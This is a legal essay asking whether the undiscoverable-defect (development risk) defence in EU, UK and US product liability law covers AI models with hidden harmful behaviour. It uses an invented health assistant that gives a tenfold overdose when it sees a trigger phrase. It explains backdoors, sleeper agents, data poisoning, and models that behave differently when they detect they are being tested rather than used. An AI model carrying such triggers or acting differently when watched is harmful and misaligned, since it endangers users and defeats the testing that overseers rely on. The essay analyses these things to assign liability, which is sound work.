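# Hidden deceptive behaviour in AI models and the undiscoverable-defect defence in product liability

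## Strict liability, its excuse for undiscoverable defects, and what a model can hide

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. In much of the world this liability is strict, meaning that the injured person need not prove the manufacturer was careless. But many legal systems excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) models that can have harmful behaviour that stays hidden during testing, and it is unsettled whether the excuse covers them.

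Suppose a company sells consumers a health assistant as a phone app. Before release, the company runs every standard safety test for medical advice, and the assistant passes them all. Months later, a user asks how much of a common painkiller to take, and the question contains a rare phrase, such as the name of a cough syrup that hasn't been sold for decades. The assistant recommends ten times the safe dose. The user takes it and suffers liver damage. Without the phrase, the assistant answers the same question correctly. Nobody at the company knew the phrase had any effect.

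The example is invented, but people have already filed lawsuits about chatbots and medication. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that he was following ChatGPT's advice (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*). Another couple allege that their daughter, who had epilepsy, came off her anti-seizure medicine on a schedule designed by ChatGPT before she died (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the Nelson case, the plaintiffs' side says OpenAI knew that people were using the product for medical triage (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). The undiscoverable-defect defence does not help a company that knew of the danger, but the company in the dosing example could at least try it.

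### What the injured user must prove

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts fault-based claims, in which the victim must prove intent or negligence, with product liability, in which the victim must prove a defect but not misconduct. The classic American formula for product liability is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed in the mid-1960s. Section 402A makes a seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller exercised "all possible care" (text in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*). The vast majority of states have adopted section 402A.

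Even under strict liability, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. Article 10 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets out this requirement, and American claimants must prove much the same things. In a case from Open Casebook, a driver crashes a car with no defect into a bicycle shop, and the shop's owners have no claim against the car's maker.

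The user with liver damage can easily prove the damage, and probably the causal link too, if the conversation survives and the user followed the advice. European law measures a defect by the safety that people have a right to expect, and advice to take ten times the safe dose falls short of that on any reading. Many AI cases will be harder to prove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that experts can struggle to prove a defect or its causal role even when the defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs, because nobody can easily trace how a given input led to a given output.

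American lawyers use the three categories of defect set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when one truck has a badly made bolt. A design defect is a danger in the intended design, so every truck has it. To prove a design defect, the claimant generally has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction about a foreseeable risk.

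The category of defect can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, a jury awarded $215,380 to the owner of a pickup whose rear axle assembly had come apart. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jurors whether a manufacturing defect caused the accident without telling them that such a defect must be a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output.

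The dosing assistant is hard to classify. Every customer uses an identical copy of the model, which suggests a design defect. But the company intended to sell safe dosing advice, so if a saboteur inserted the cough-syrup rule, every copy departs from what the company intended, which suggests a manufacturing defect. A claimant would much prefer the manufacturing label, because the Restatement includes foreseeability in its definitions of design and warning defects but not in its definition of a manufacturing defect. The claimant could then largely avoid arguing about what anyone could have known in advance.

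### The excuse in Europe and in the United States

The excuse matters only once the claimant has shown a defect, and Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* treats defectiveness as a precondition for it. European law keeps proof of the defect separate from the question of whether the producer is excused. The two partly overlap in American design and warning claims, because the claimant must show a foreseeable risk to establish the defect.

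Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e) of the European Product Liability Directive of 1985, a producer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product went into circulation. Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 without clinical trials and caused malformations in about 4,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. After thalidomide, lawmakers disagreed about whether producers should be liable for undiscoverable dangers. Germany's medicines law of 1976 made drug companies liable for them, and the European Commission's draft directive of the same year would have extended that rule to all products. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption. The 1985 Directive was a compromise that included the defence but let each member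 state remove it, as Spain did for food and medicines. The defence remains in the new Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

American states have no single counterpart, and "state-of-the-art defence" can mean several different rules. In Missouri, the maker must prove that the danger was unknown and "could not reasonably be discovered" when the product went on sale, under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *State of the art, defined* (2011). Among strict liability claims, this defeats only those for failure to warn. In New Jersey, the rule concerns design. The claimant must first show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The maker must then prove that no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function, according to the model jury instructions in the New Jersey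 Courts' *Design Defect — Defenses* (1999). Indiana's rule is more favourable to the maker. A product that conformed to the generally recognised state of the art is presumed free of defects unless the claimant rebuts the presumption, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *DTCI*. Where the rule is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

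In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about warnings, New Jersey's highest court required the maker to prove what the field knew. It reasoned that the maker is better placed to prove this because it is the expert, often tests its own product, and put the product on the market for profit. That reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an AI developer, which may be the only party able to inspect its own model.

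The difference between Missouri's rule and New Jersey's could decide the dosing case. In Missouri the parties would argue about whether anyone could reasonably have discovered the cough-syrup rule. In New Jersey the user could propose a cheap alternative design in which a separate, conventional program compares every dose with a published table and blocks anything above the maximum. The filter would have prevented the injury even if nobody had learned that the phrase existed. The company would then have to prove that the filter was infeasible or would have spoiled the product, which looks difficult for a consumer painkiller. The user would have a weaker proposal if the hidden behaviour were in a general-purpose assistant, because there is no table of correct answers to check it against.

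### How behaviour can hide in a model

The model inside the assistant consists of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. The software converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in many successive steps, and produces a probability for each possible next word fragment. No one chooses the weights by hand. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a conventional programmer writes out the instructions for solving a problem, whereas machine learning fits a mathematical model to data. This fitting is called training. To train a language model, the software repeatedly predicts the next fragment in a huge body of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as careful conversations about medicines.

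If training has produced a rule that multiplies the dose by ten when the cough syrup appears, the rule exists only as a pattern across a great many weights, so an engineer cannot find a line in the assistant's files that states it. The phrase that activates the rule is called the trigger. Until it appears, the model's answers may be indistinguishable from those of a model without the rule.

Developers use red-teaming and interpretability to look for bad behaviour in a model. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave before others do, and they judge it by its answers. Interpretability methods also examine the model's internal computations. One of the simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text. Researchers train the probe on examples they have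 already labelled as honest or deceptive, so it may miss a hidden behaviour that looks nothing like those examples.

Testing a model from the outside can fail because there are too many possible triggers to try. A trigger five text fragments long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, could be any of 50,000⁵ sequences, or about 3 × 10²³. A machine that tried a million of them every second would need roughly ten billion years to try them all. Blind search is therefore impractical, but someone who can examine the weights, or who has a good guess about what sort of phrase an attacker would pick, might still find the trigger.

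The cough-syrup rule could have got into the assistant in several ways, and the legal position may depend on which one it was.

Somebody with access to the training process, whether an employee, a contractor, or the supplier of a model on which the company built its own, may have planted the hidden behaviour on purpose. Planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent if it was trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to act harmfully. Whoever planted the backdoor knew about the defect from the start. The excuse is hopeless if that person was running the company, but if it was a disgruntled contractor, the company can still argue that the knowledge was not available to anyone else.

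The rule may instead have come from poisoned data. Developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where an attacker can publish pages that pair the syrup's name with an overdose. The company then unknowingly trains the backdoor into its own model, even though no one inside the company has been disloyal.

The behaviour may also be unintended. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well during training, and a model may behave differently once conditions change. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the mundane example of vision systems, which can fail to recognise objects under new lighting or from a new angle because the images in use differ from those in training. Situational misbehaviour is harmful behaviour, planted or not, that appears in use but not under test. It is more serious when the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real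 use. There may then be no secret phrase, and the syrup's name might be just one of many small signs that a real person is asking.

Checking staff and suppliers might expose a planted backdoor, and filtering the training data might catch poisoned pages, without anyone examining the model. Neither precaution would help against misbehaviour that nobody deliberately introduced.

### Undetected and undetectable

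The company's test records prove that its own tests did not detect the rule, but the development risk defence requires proof that the state of knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to detect it. A company that missed a defect after skipping a published test, or running a weak version of it, cannot rely on the defence. Missouri's word "reasonably" gives a maker some room to argue that a test existed but was too slow or expensive to expect of anyone, whereas Article 7(e) contains no such word.

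Whether the excuse covers a given piece of hidden behaviour comes down to four questions.

1. **Was this kind of danger known?** The answer depends heavily on how broadly one describes the danger. Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability is an implicit risk in every AI product and so cannot count as an unknown one. On a description that broad, almost no AI developer could use the defence, a result he would welcome, since he wants lawmakers to abolish it for such products or courts to read it very narrowly. A developer would prefer a description such as "overdose advice set off by the name of an old cough syrup", which nobody had ever heard of. "Backdoors that a phrase can activate" lies somewhere between the two, and seems the fairer description.

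2. **Could anyone have found this instance?** Engineers may know perfectly well that language models can contain backdoors and still be unable to say whether this assistant has one. That is the situation of a known kind and a hidden instance: the danger occurs in products of this type, but no test shows which item has it.

3. **Was the method accessible?** A detection technique that exists only inside a rival's laboratory is knowledge of a sort, but the company had no practical way to use it. European law limits the relevant knowledge to what was accessible, without regard to what the particular maker happened to know. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation and AI tools have made it harder to plead ignorance of published work.

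4. **At what date does the court judge all this?** In Florida, under the Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability*, the state of the art in a design case is that at the time of manufacture, not at the time of injury. The 1985 Directive likewise fixed the moment when the product went into circulation, while the new one also refers to the period of the manufacturer's control, in which the maker authorises changes to a product or can supply updates. If the company released its assistant in January, a university published a working backdoor detector in June, and the user took the overdose in September, the choice of date could settle the case.

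## Commission v United Kingdom (1997): whose knowledge counts

The rule that only accessible knowledge counts comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The European Commission, which can take member states to court for failing to carry out European law, sued the United Kingdom over how it had written the development risk defence into the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. The Commission argued that section 4(1)(e) broadened the defence so much that it turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the case, but first explained what the defence in Article 7(e) of the 1985 Directive means, and later courts and commentators have worked from that explanation.

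| | Article 7(e) of the Directive | Section 4(1)(e) of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of knowledge | "scientific and technical knowledge" | the same words |
| Date | when the producer "put the product into circulation" | "the relevant time" |
| Whose ability to find the defect matters | nobody in particular | "a producer of products of the same description" |
| The defence fails if the knowledge was enough | "to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered" | that this producer "might be expected to have discovered the defect" |

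The Commission's complaint was about the last two rows. Article 7(e) refers to a state of knowledge, so a producer has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. Section 4(1)(e) refers to what one might expect of a producer in the same trade, and the Commission feared that a British company would escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions. Suppose makers of health apps never scan for backdoors, but security researchers have published a scan that would have exposed the cough-syrup rule in the dosing assistant. On the Commission's reading, the company that made the assistant would be liable under the Directive but could escape liability under the Act.

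The British government agreed that the Directive's test was objective and said that the Act contained the same test. In its view, the relevant knowledge was what one could objectively expect producers of that class to have, regardless of what the individual producer knew.

### The test in paragraphs 26 to 29

In paragraph 26, the Court held that Article 7(e) is not specifically about the "practices and safety standards" of the producer's sector. What counts is everything that scientists and engineers knew when the product went into circulation, up to "the most advanced level". The health-app company therefore cannot compare itself with other health-app companies. If academic machine-learning researchers know the most about backdoors, their knowledge is the standard, even for a small firm that bought its model from somebody else.

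Under paragraph 27, what the individual producer actually knew or could have known is irrelevant, because the law presumes that it knew the objective state of knowledge. A company therefore does not help its defence by proving that it had no research staff or that nobody there read the journals.

In paragraph 28 the Court added a limit that helps producers. It read Article 7(e) as implying that the knowledge "must have been accessible" when the product went into circulation. Under paragraph 29, the producer must prove that the most advanced objective knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but inaccessible knowledge does not count against the producer. The Court acknowledged that the accessibility requirement "raises difficulties of interpretation" and left these to national courts, which could refer questions back to it.

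Those difficulties are real. Under paragraph 27 the producer's own circumstances are irrelevant, yet knowledge is always accessible *to* somebody, with some amount of effort, and the Court did not say to whom or with how much. The best guide is the Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro. (An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges before they decide. The judges need not follow the advice, though here they cited his Opinion in paragraph 26.)

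Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* recounts Tesauro's comparison of two studies. An American university produces one and publishes it in an international English-language journal. An academic in Manchuria does similar research and publishes it in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Howells (1999), in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, reports Tesauro's conclusion that the law does not expect a producer to know of the Chinese study. The state of knowledge includes everything in the information circuit of the scientific community as a whole, subject to a reasonableness test based on the research's actual opportunities to circulate. The European test therefore considers reasonableness only in judging how well information travels, not how diligently the producer looked for it.

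The Manchurian example is less persuasive now. As Hogan Lovells points out, the Court decided the case when digital search was new, and Izquierdo Grau's argument about machine translation applies directly to the example. In its article on Mondaq, the firm also concedes that appraising the literature takes extensive resources and expertise, and suggests using AI search tools. An AI developer would have a weak objection to this burden, since it may well sell a product that can find and translate the Chinese paper.

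### Findings that most experts doubt

The Court did not discuss research that most experts reject when it first appears. Howells reads "the most advanced" knowledge as presumably including findings that later prove correct, even if people doubted them at the time. To show what follows, he describes the life of a risk in five stages:

1. Nobody has discovered it.
2. Somebody discovers it.
3. The finding spreads, but only a minority of experts accept it.
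4. Most experts accept it, and some still disagree for valid reasons.
5. It is part of recognised knowledge.

A producer in a negligence case is generally safe until the fifth stage, because it can point out that the rest of the industry took the same approach. Howells argues that under the Directive, the producer loses the defence by the third stage. He concedes that the requirement of dissemination makes European strict liability look much like negligence. In his account, the remaining difference is mostly how widely experts must have accepted the finding.

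This difference could be large for AI. Researchers might disagree for years over whether a particular probe detects deception. If the sceptics turn out to be wrong, a company that sided with them in good faith would have a decent defence to a negligence claim but a poor one under Article 7(e).

Howells was writing about the millennium bug, a software defect that also had a dormant trigger. Programs that stored years as two digits worked normally until the date changed to 1 January 2000. He thought the development risk defence could not apply, because the technical literature had discussed the problem by 1990 and a ten-year time limit ruled out claims about anything supplied before then. It would not have mattered that whole sectors of industry had never heard of the problem. Backdoors are harder to check for than two-digit years in code, because an engineer who knows that backdoors exist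 still cannot find one by reading a model's weights.

### Why the Commission still lost

The Commission raised six complaints about the Act in 1989, but by the time it sued in 1995 it had dropped all but this one. In such proceedings the Commission must prove the infringement and may not rely on presumptions. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission had stressed particular words in section 4(1)(e) without showing that British law as a whole failed to achieve the Directive's result.

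The Court relied partly on the text of the Act, which puts the burden of proof on the producer, places no restriction on the state and degree of knowledge that a court may consider, and does not expressly make the defence depend on the subjective knowledge of a careful producer. The Court also reasoned that the Commission could not cite any national decision that had interpreted section 4(1)(e) inconsistently with the Directive, and that section 1(1) of the Act required the courts to construe it in conformity with the Directive.

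Howells observes that this is not quite the same as finding the United Kingdom in compliance. The government also won on a stricter test than the one it had proposed. It had tied the relevant knowledge to producers of a given class, but the Court's statement of the test does not mention any such class.

British courts do seem to have read the Act as the Court assumed they would. In the litigation over infected blood, both sides accepted that the relevant knowledge was the most advanced available to anyone, provided it was accessible, according to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C judgment*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, describes the courts as construing section 4(1)(e) narrowly, out of concern that it would water down strict liability. (British lawyers often call it the "state of the art" defence, but it is the European defence, not one of the American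 ones.)

Defences of this type also exist outside Europe. *Product Liability 2022*, a guide to Chinese law (Holthuis and Jiao, 2022), covers a "state-of-the-art and development risk defence".

### An elastic strap and the missing accident reports

The Court of Appeal in London had to deal with the two wordings in December 2000, in *Iman Abouzaid v Mothercare (Uk) Ltd*. Ten years earlier, a 12-year-old boy was helping his mother attach a "Cosytoes", a fleece-lined sleeping bag, to his younger brother's pushchair. It fastened around the back with two elasticated straps, according to *Court of Appeal (Pill LJ, Chadwick LJ, Wright J) 21 December 2000*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS. A strap sprang back and injured his eye.

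The judges heard the argument that the Act went wider than the Directive. They answered that they had to interpret the Act in the light of the Directive's wording and purpose, the phrase the European Court had used in 1997. They found the product defective, although they thought the case "close to the borderline". The danger was that someone could lose control of a stretched strap and it could recoil into a person's eye.

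Mothercare's development risk defence failed, as it should have on these facts. Anyone in 1990 could have discovered that the stretched elastic would recoil by fitting the bag to a pushchair and letting go of the strap, which required no new science.

A lack of accident reports does not show that a danger was undiscoverable, though a seller in this position will naturally point to it. Accident reports record only how often a danger has hurt people, and a product can be on sale for years without an injury even though a simple test would reveal its defect in an afternoon. If having no reports were enough for the defence, the first person injured would usually lose their claim.

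The makers of the dosing assistant might similarly point to ten million conversations without a complaint. That is decent evidence that the trigger is rare, which might matter in a negligence claim, but it is weak evidence that nobody could have found it. The company is still in a better position than Mothercare was, because no one could expose the cough-syrup rule just by trying the product a few times.

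CMS call some of the judges' reasoning "highly questionable", but accept that the result may be correct. They ask whether an old product was defective all along if the way it was made was reasonable at the time but has since become unreasonable. This concern applies with some force to AI models, because methods for testing them change much faster than methods for making pushchair accessories.

### What is accessible in AI research

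No court appears to have applied paragraph 28 to research on AI models. Some answers about how it would apply follow fairly directly from the judgment, while others are guesses about what a national court would do.

AI researchers often publish first as a preprint, a manuscript posted online before peer review. A preprint is probably accessible from the day it appears. It is free and easy to search for, so it is more likely to circulate than Tesauro's American journal article was in 1997. The Court did not require peer review or give producers a grace period, so a detector published on Monday would in principle count against a model released on Tuesday. A national judge might well use Tesauro's remark about actual opportunities to circulate to allow the producer a few weeks.

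The preprint must also contain enough information to make the defect discoverable. A preprint describing a detector that catches planted triggers in small models does not establish that anyone could have used the detector on a model a hundred times larger. The parties would need expert evidence on that point.

Published conference proceedings count as accessible knowledge, but a talk might not. Howells doubts that presenting research at a conference always makes it accessible, especially if the proceedings are not public, and he thinks that telling colleagues may not be enough either. On that view, describing a detector at an invitation-only workshop would probably not make it accessible.

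An unpublished finding inside a rival's laboratory almost certainly does not count, because if a printed article in a regional journal was out of reach, a secret result must be too. So the less AI companies publish about finding hidden behaviour, the more room each of them has to use the defence. The answer is less clear if the rival keeps its method secret but sells scans to anyone. The company being sued could then have bought a scan and discovered the defect without knowing how the scan worked. The Court had no reason to consider this in 1997, and a national court would have to decide whether access to a service amounts to access to knowledge.

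The defence ought to fail if the company's own researchers had found the rule. The company's lawyer could cite paragraph 27, where the Court said that the producer's actual knowledge is not the test, and argue that an unpublished result is not part of the objective state of knowledge. This argument looks weak, because the result shows that the rule could be discovered, and the company plainly had access to that knowledge. The defence should also fail if the safety team had a working detector and the product team never ran it. The judgment does not address either situation, so both conclusions are inferences from the purpose of the defence.

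The hardest case is a defect that could be found only with expensive computing. Suppose a published method would have found the trigger, but running it on this model would have cost £20 million. The knowledge was accessible, and the Court did not mention expense. Tesauro's reasonableness test concerns how information circulates, not the cost of acting on it. Letting a company plead cost would also bring back the negligence question of what a careful producer would have spent. So the better reading seems to be that high cost is no excuse. There must be some limit, because a blind search that would take ten billion years does not "enable" anyone to discover a defect, but the Court did not say where that limit lies.

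It is also unclear whether knowledge counts before anyone has put it together. Howells thinks people could have discovered most risks earlier by combining what was already available, and he treats such a risk as undiscovered until someone makes the connection. One could read the word "enable" more strictly, so that a defect would count as discoverable if two published papers, taken together, would have led a competent researcher to the trigger. This stricter reading is easier to defend now than in 1999 because AI systems can search and combine thousands of papers.

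### Reform in the United Kingdom

The new European Directive restates the test for EU member states, but the United Kingdom has left the EU and keeps the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. As in force on 1 January 2024, section 1(1) of the Act still required courts to interpret its product liability rules in line with the product liability Directive, so the 1997 test remains relevant in the UK.

The Law Commission, which recommends law reform to Parliament, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cite concerns from specialist lawyers, industry, consumer groups and insurers. According to its *Product liability* project page, the Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

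The Commission provisionally proposes to keep the existing defences, updated to work for digital products, but to change other parts of the law more. The definition of "product" would expressly include software and AI systems, even when supplied only by download. At present, the British user of a dosing app might lose before the court considered the defence, because it is unclear whether the Act covers apps. The Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, so a court would assume the defect unless the producer disproved it. If Parliament enacted these proposals, claimants would find it easier to establish a defect in an AI model, and more cases would probably depend on the defence in section 4(1)(e).

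The Commission faces pressure from both sides. Freshfields, a law firm, told it that overly dramatic reforms in favour of claimants would burden business and discourage investment, and noted that the review's terms of reference make innovation a consideration. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's work. The government has not yet said whether it wants civil liability, statutory duties on software vendors, or both.

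## Infected blood and exploding bottles: a known danger no test could find in the single item

The 1997 judgment settled whose knowledge counts and required that the knowledge be accessible, but it did not settle what the knowledge must be about. Article 7(e) refers to "the existence of the defect", which could mean the defect in the particular item that hurt someone or the defect in products of that type.

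If the dosing assistant's backdoor is a hidden instance of a known kind of defect, the company that made it has a defence under the first meaning but not under the second. German, English and Dutch judges had to choose between the two meanings in cases about mineral water and blood, and they did not all agree.

### The bottle that got away

On 27 June 1990 a nine-year-old girl in Germany fetched two bottles of mineral water from her parents' cellar. She put them on the floor to close the door, and one exploded as she was about to pick them up again. Splinters of glass entered her left eye and, despite an operation, reduced her sight to 60%.

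Her claim reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof. The judgment, BGH (1995), describes the factory in detail because the bottler argued that it had checked everything. It refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour. Workers inspected the bottles before and after both washing and filling. A machine shone a light through the base and mouth of each one. A pressure chamber then put them under 5 bar, a third more than the fizzy water would exert. Experts said that these controls met the state of the art, and that no system could stop every bottle with a hairline crack from leaving the factory. Two lower courts had dismissed the claim.

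The BGH allowed her appeal on 9 May 1995. The evidence left two possible causes. A materials laboratory had found a chip about 4 mm wide at the point of fracture, and the judges thought such a chip could easily be detected, so the defence could not cover it. The lower court had assumed a hairline crack instead, and the BGH held that the bottler would be liable for that too. Consumers expect a water bottle to have no crack that could make it explode, even if nobody can find such cracks. The defence covers only development risks, and the courts had long known about the danger of refilled glass bottles.

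That settled the claim for her material losses. For pain and suffering she had to rely on ordinary tort law, which requires fault, so the quality of the inspections mattered a great deal. The BGH sent this part of the case back for a rehearing and raised pointed doubts about the inspections. The factory tested these thick bottles at 5 bar, although thinner ones got 5.5 to 6. After the first check, the inspectors had to look at four bottles every second. Still, if the cause was an invisible crack and the pressure test had been adequate, the bottler would owe nothing for pain and suffering, even though it was liable for her material losses.

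The judgment gives two reasons for refusing the defence, and one can apply without the other. First, according to the headnote in HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), a bulletin from a German federation of accident insurers, only a design defect can qualify for the defence, never a manufacturing defect. Second, people already knew of the danger. Both reasons rule out the defence for a cracked bottle. A defect in an AI model is hard to classify as either a design or a manufacturing defect, and the defence might fail only because the danger was already known.

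### Hepatitis C and the rule against known risks

Six years later an English judge made the second reason the whole test. In the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), the claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products from 1 March 1988 onwards. Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could pass on hepatitis, and by 1975 they had realised that something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses was causing some cases. In the UK they thought that 1% to 3% of donated blood carried it.

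At first, nobody could test for the virus directly. In May 1988 the American company Chiron announced that it had identified the virus, and in April 1989 another company disclosed the details of a screening test. England and Wales began routine screening on 1 September 1991. The claimants did not allege that anyone had been careless.

Mr Justice Burton first had to decide whether an infected bag of blood was defective. He divided products into standard ones, which perform as the producer intends, and non-standard ones, which cause injury because they differ from the rest of the series. The National Blood Authority argued that an infected bag was no different from any other, because all blood carried the same small risk. He called this "a very philosophical approach" and observed that one could say the same about a batch of tyres in which one in a million had a weak spot. Doctors knew of the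 risk but rarely told their patients. He held that the one bag in a hundred that would infect a patient was non-standard, and that it was defective because the public had a right to expect clean blood.

He refused to consider whether the Authority could have avoided the infection, because the Directive was meant to spare claimants from having to prove fault. He had just heard about twenty days of evidence on what a blood service ought to have done, and he thought it looked very much like a negligence trial. Another High Court judge disagreed with this part of the judgment in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, and held that a court may consider how easily a risk could be reduced when it decides whether a product is defective. That disagreement is about the definition of a defect, not the defence.

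On the defence, the Authority said "the defect" meant the infection in the particular bag, which no test could reliably reveal. The claimants said it meant the infection of blood in general, which everybody in the field knew about. Burton J thought the wording allowed either meaning and decided the point on the Directive's purpose. He held that once accessible information shows that a product sometimes has a certain defect, the producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk". The defence protects producers from unknown risks so as not to discourage innovation, and the Authority's reading would have extended that protection to known risks.

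He also relied on Advocate General Tesauro's statement that a producer can guard against foreseeable risks through research or insurance. A producer can insure against such a risk whether or not anyone can find the dangerous item.

Under the English ruling, a producer is liable for a known kind of danger even if it cannot be found in the individual item. Burton J said a non-standard product "may qualify once" for the defence, while the problem behind it is still unknown. After the problem becomes known, no producer can use the defence for it, however good its tests are.

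A danger can count as known before anyone has identified its cause. When the earliest claimants received their transfusions, nobody had announced the discovery of the virus or a test for it, but the danger counted as known because patients kept developing hepatitis after transfusion. An AI company should therefore get little help from arguing that nobody understands how a network comes to store a hidden rule, if people have seen networks do it.

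The evidence on hepatitis came from real patients, whereas researchers planted most of the known backdoors themselves. I doubt this difference would let the company use the defence, because Tesauro thought that even one isolated opinion about a product's potential danger takes the risk outside it, and Burton J treated that view as the law.

### A test that catches four in ten

Burton J thought a higher court might disagree with him, so he also worked out who would have won on the Authority's reading. These findings did not affect the result, but they show how a court might deal with a test that detects some hidden defects and misses others.

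Two indirect or "surrogate" tests had been available throughout. One measured a liver enzyme called ALT, which is often high in people with hepatitis but also in heavy drinkers. The other detected antibodies to hepatitis B, because a donor who had been exposed to that virus was thought more likely to have been exposed to the unknown one too. The United States introduced both tests from September 1986, and the UK introduced neither. Burton J found that the UK should have been using both and added the proper screening test from 1 March 1990. He then asked whether the Authority could prove that these tests would, more likely than not, have missed the infection.

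| Date of transfusion and strain of virus | Tests that should have been in use | Infected donations caught | Defence on the Authority's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1988 to March 1990, all strains | two surrogate tests | 40% | succeeds |
| From March 1990, genotype 1 | surrogate tests and screening | 95% | fails |
| From March 1990, genotype 2 | surrogate tests and screening | 70% | fails |
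| From March 1990, genotype 3 | surrogate tests and screening | 86% | fails |

The dividing line is 50%, which follows from the ordinary civil standard of proof. For the less common strains, the combination of tests brought detection above that line, since screening alone would have caught only 32% of them. The same threshold would apply to an AI company that argued for the Authority's reading. Several detectors, none of which finds most backdoors alone, could together defeat the defence.

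The Authority also made what the judge called a technical argument, that the surrogate tests did not identify hepatitis C but only gave a reason to throw the bag away. He held that this was enough, because a precaution that eliminates a defect counts as discovering it, even if nobody learns what the defect was. This could matter a good deal for models, because if a round of retraining would have erased the cough-syrup rule, a court following him would treat the rule as discoverable, even though the engineers would never have learned which phrase triggered it.

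Nor did he allow producers any time to catch up with the literature. He read Tesauro's remark about opportunities to circulate as being about whether information can circulate at all, and his own example of inaccessible knowledge was unpublished research that a company keeps in its laboratory. In England, then, a developer probably can't count on a few weeks' grace after somebody publishes a new detector. (For the fallback findings he did allow time to introduce the screening test, with some misgiving.)

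On the day of the judgment, Lister (2001), a civil servant, told the health minister Lord Hunt in a memo that the ruling created "a very strict liability regime" with potentially major implications for the National Health Service. Ministers decided not to appeal. Hunt explained in a written answer that they did not want to subject the claimants to further uncertainty (House of Lords, *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA*, 2001). No higher court therefore tested the ruling in that case, and it remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may find persuasive.

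### HIV in the window period

The Amsterdam District Court had taken the opposite view on 3 February 1999, in *Scholten v Sanquin*. The claimant received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The Dutch blood service screened donations for HIV, but this donor was apparently still in the window period, when an infection is too recent for the test to detect.

The court found the blood defective, according to *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a case summary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. The public was entitled to expect blood completely free of HIV, since few people knew of the remaining risk, which the blood service put at one in a million. But the court held that the defence depends on whether the producer could avoid the danger as well as on whether anyone knew of it. The patient lost because nobody could detect HIV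 during the window period.

There is a decent textual argument for this. Article 7(b) excuses a producer if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. There "the defect" must mean the one in the individual product, and it would be odd for the word to change its meaning three lines later. If the lawmakers had meant "the risk of a defect", they could have written that. The Directive's preamble also calls for a fair apportionment of risk, which a producer who has run every workable test might reasonably invoke.

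The blood service in London also had some support from an Australian case. In August 2000 the Federal Court of Australia rejected a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. Everybody knew that oysters could carry the virus, but nobody could have detected it in the oysters on sale. However, the wording of the Australian statute is more helpful to producers, because the test is whether anyone could discover "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss. The High Court of Justice also doubted whether the parties in the oyster case had argued the point.

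The Dutch court's reasoning is weaker than the textual argument. A newer test for the virus's genetic material already existed but was not ready for routine screening. The court concluded that using this test was not practically possible, so nobody could have expected the blood service to use it. Asking what can be expected of a producer is close to asking whether it was negligent, a question the European Court had kept out of Article 7(e) two years before. Burton J thought the reference to expectation was out of place, and could not tell whether anyone had put the claimants' argument to the Dutch judges. The BIICL summary says the Dutch court was wrong to dismiss the claim.

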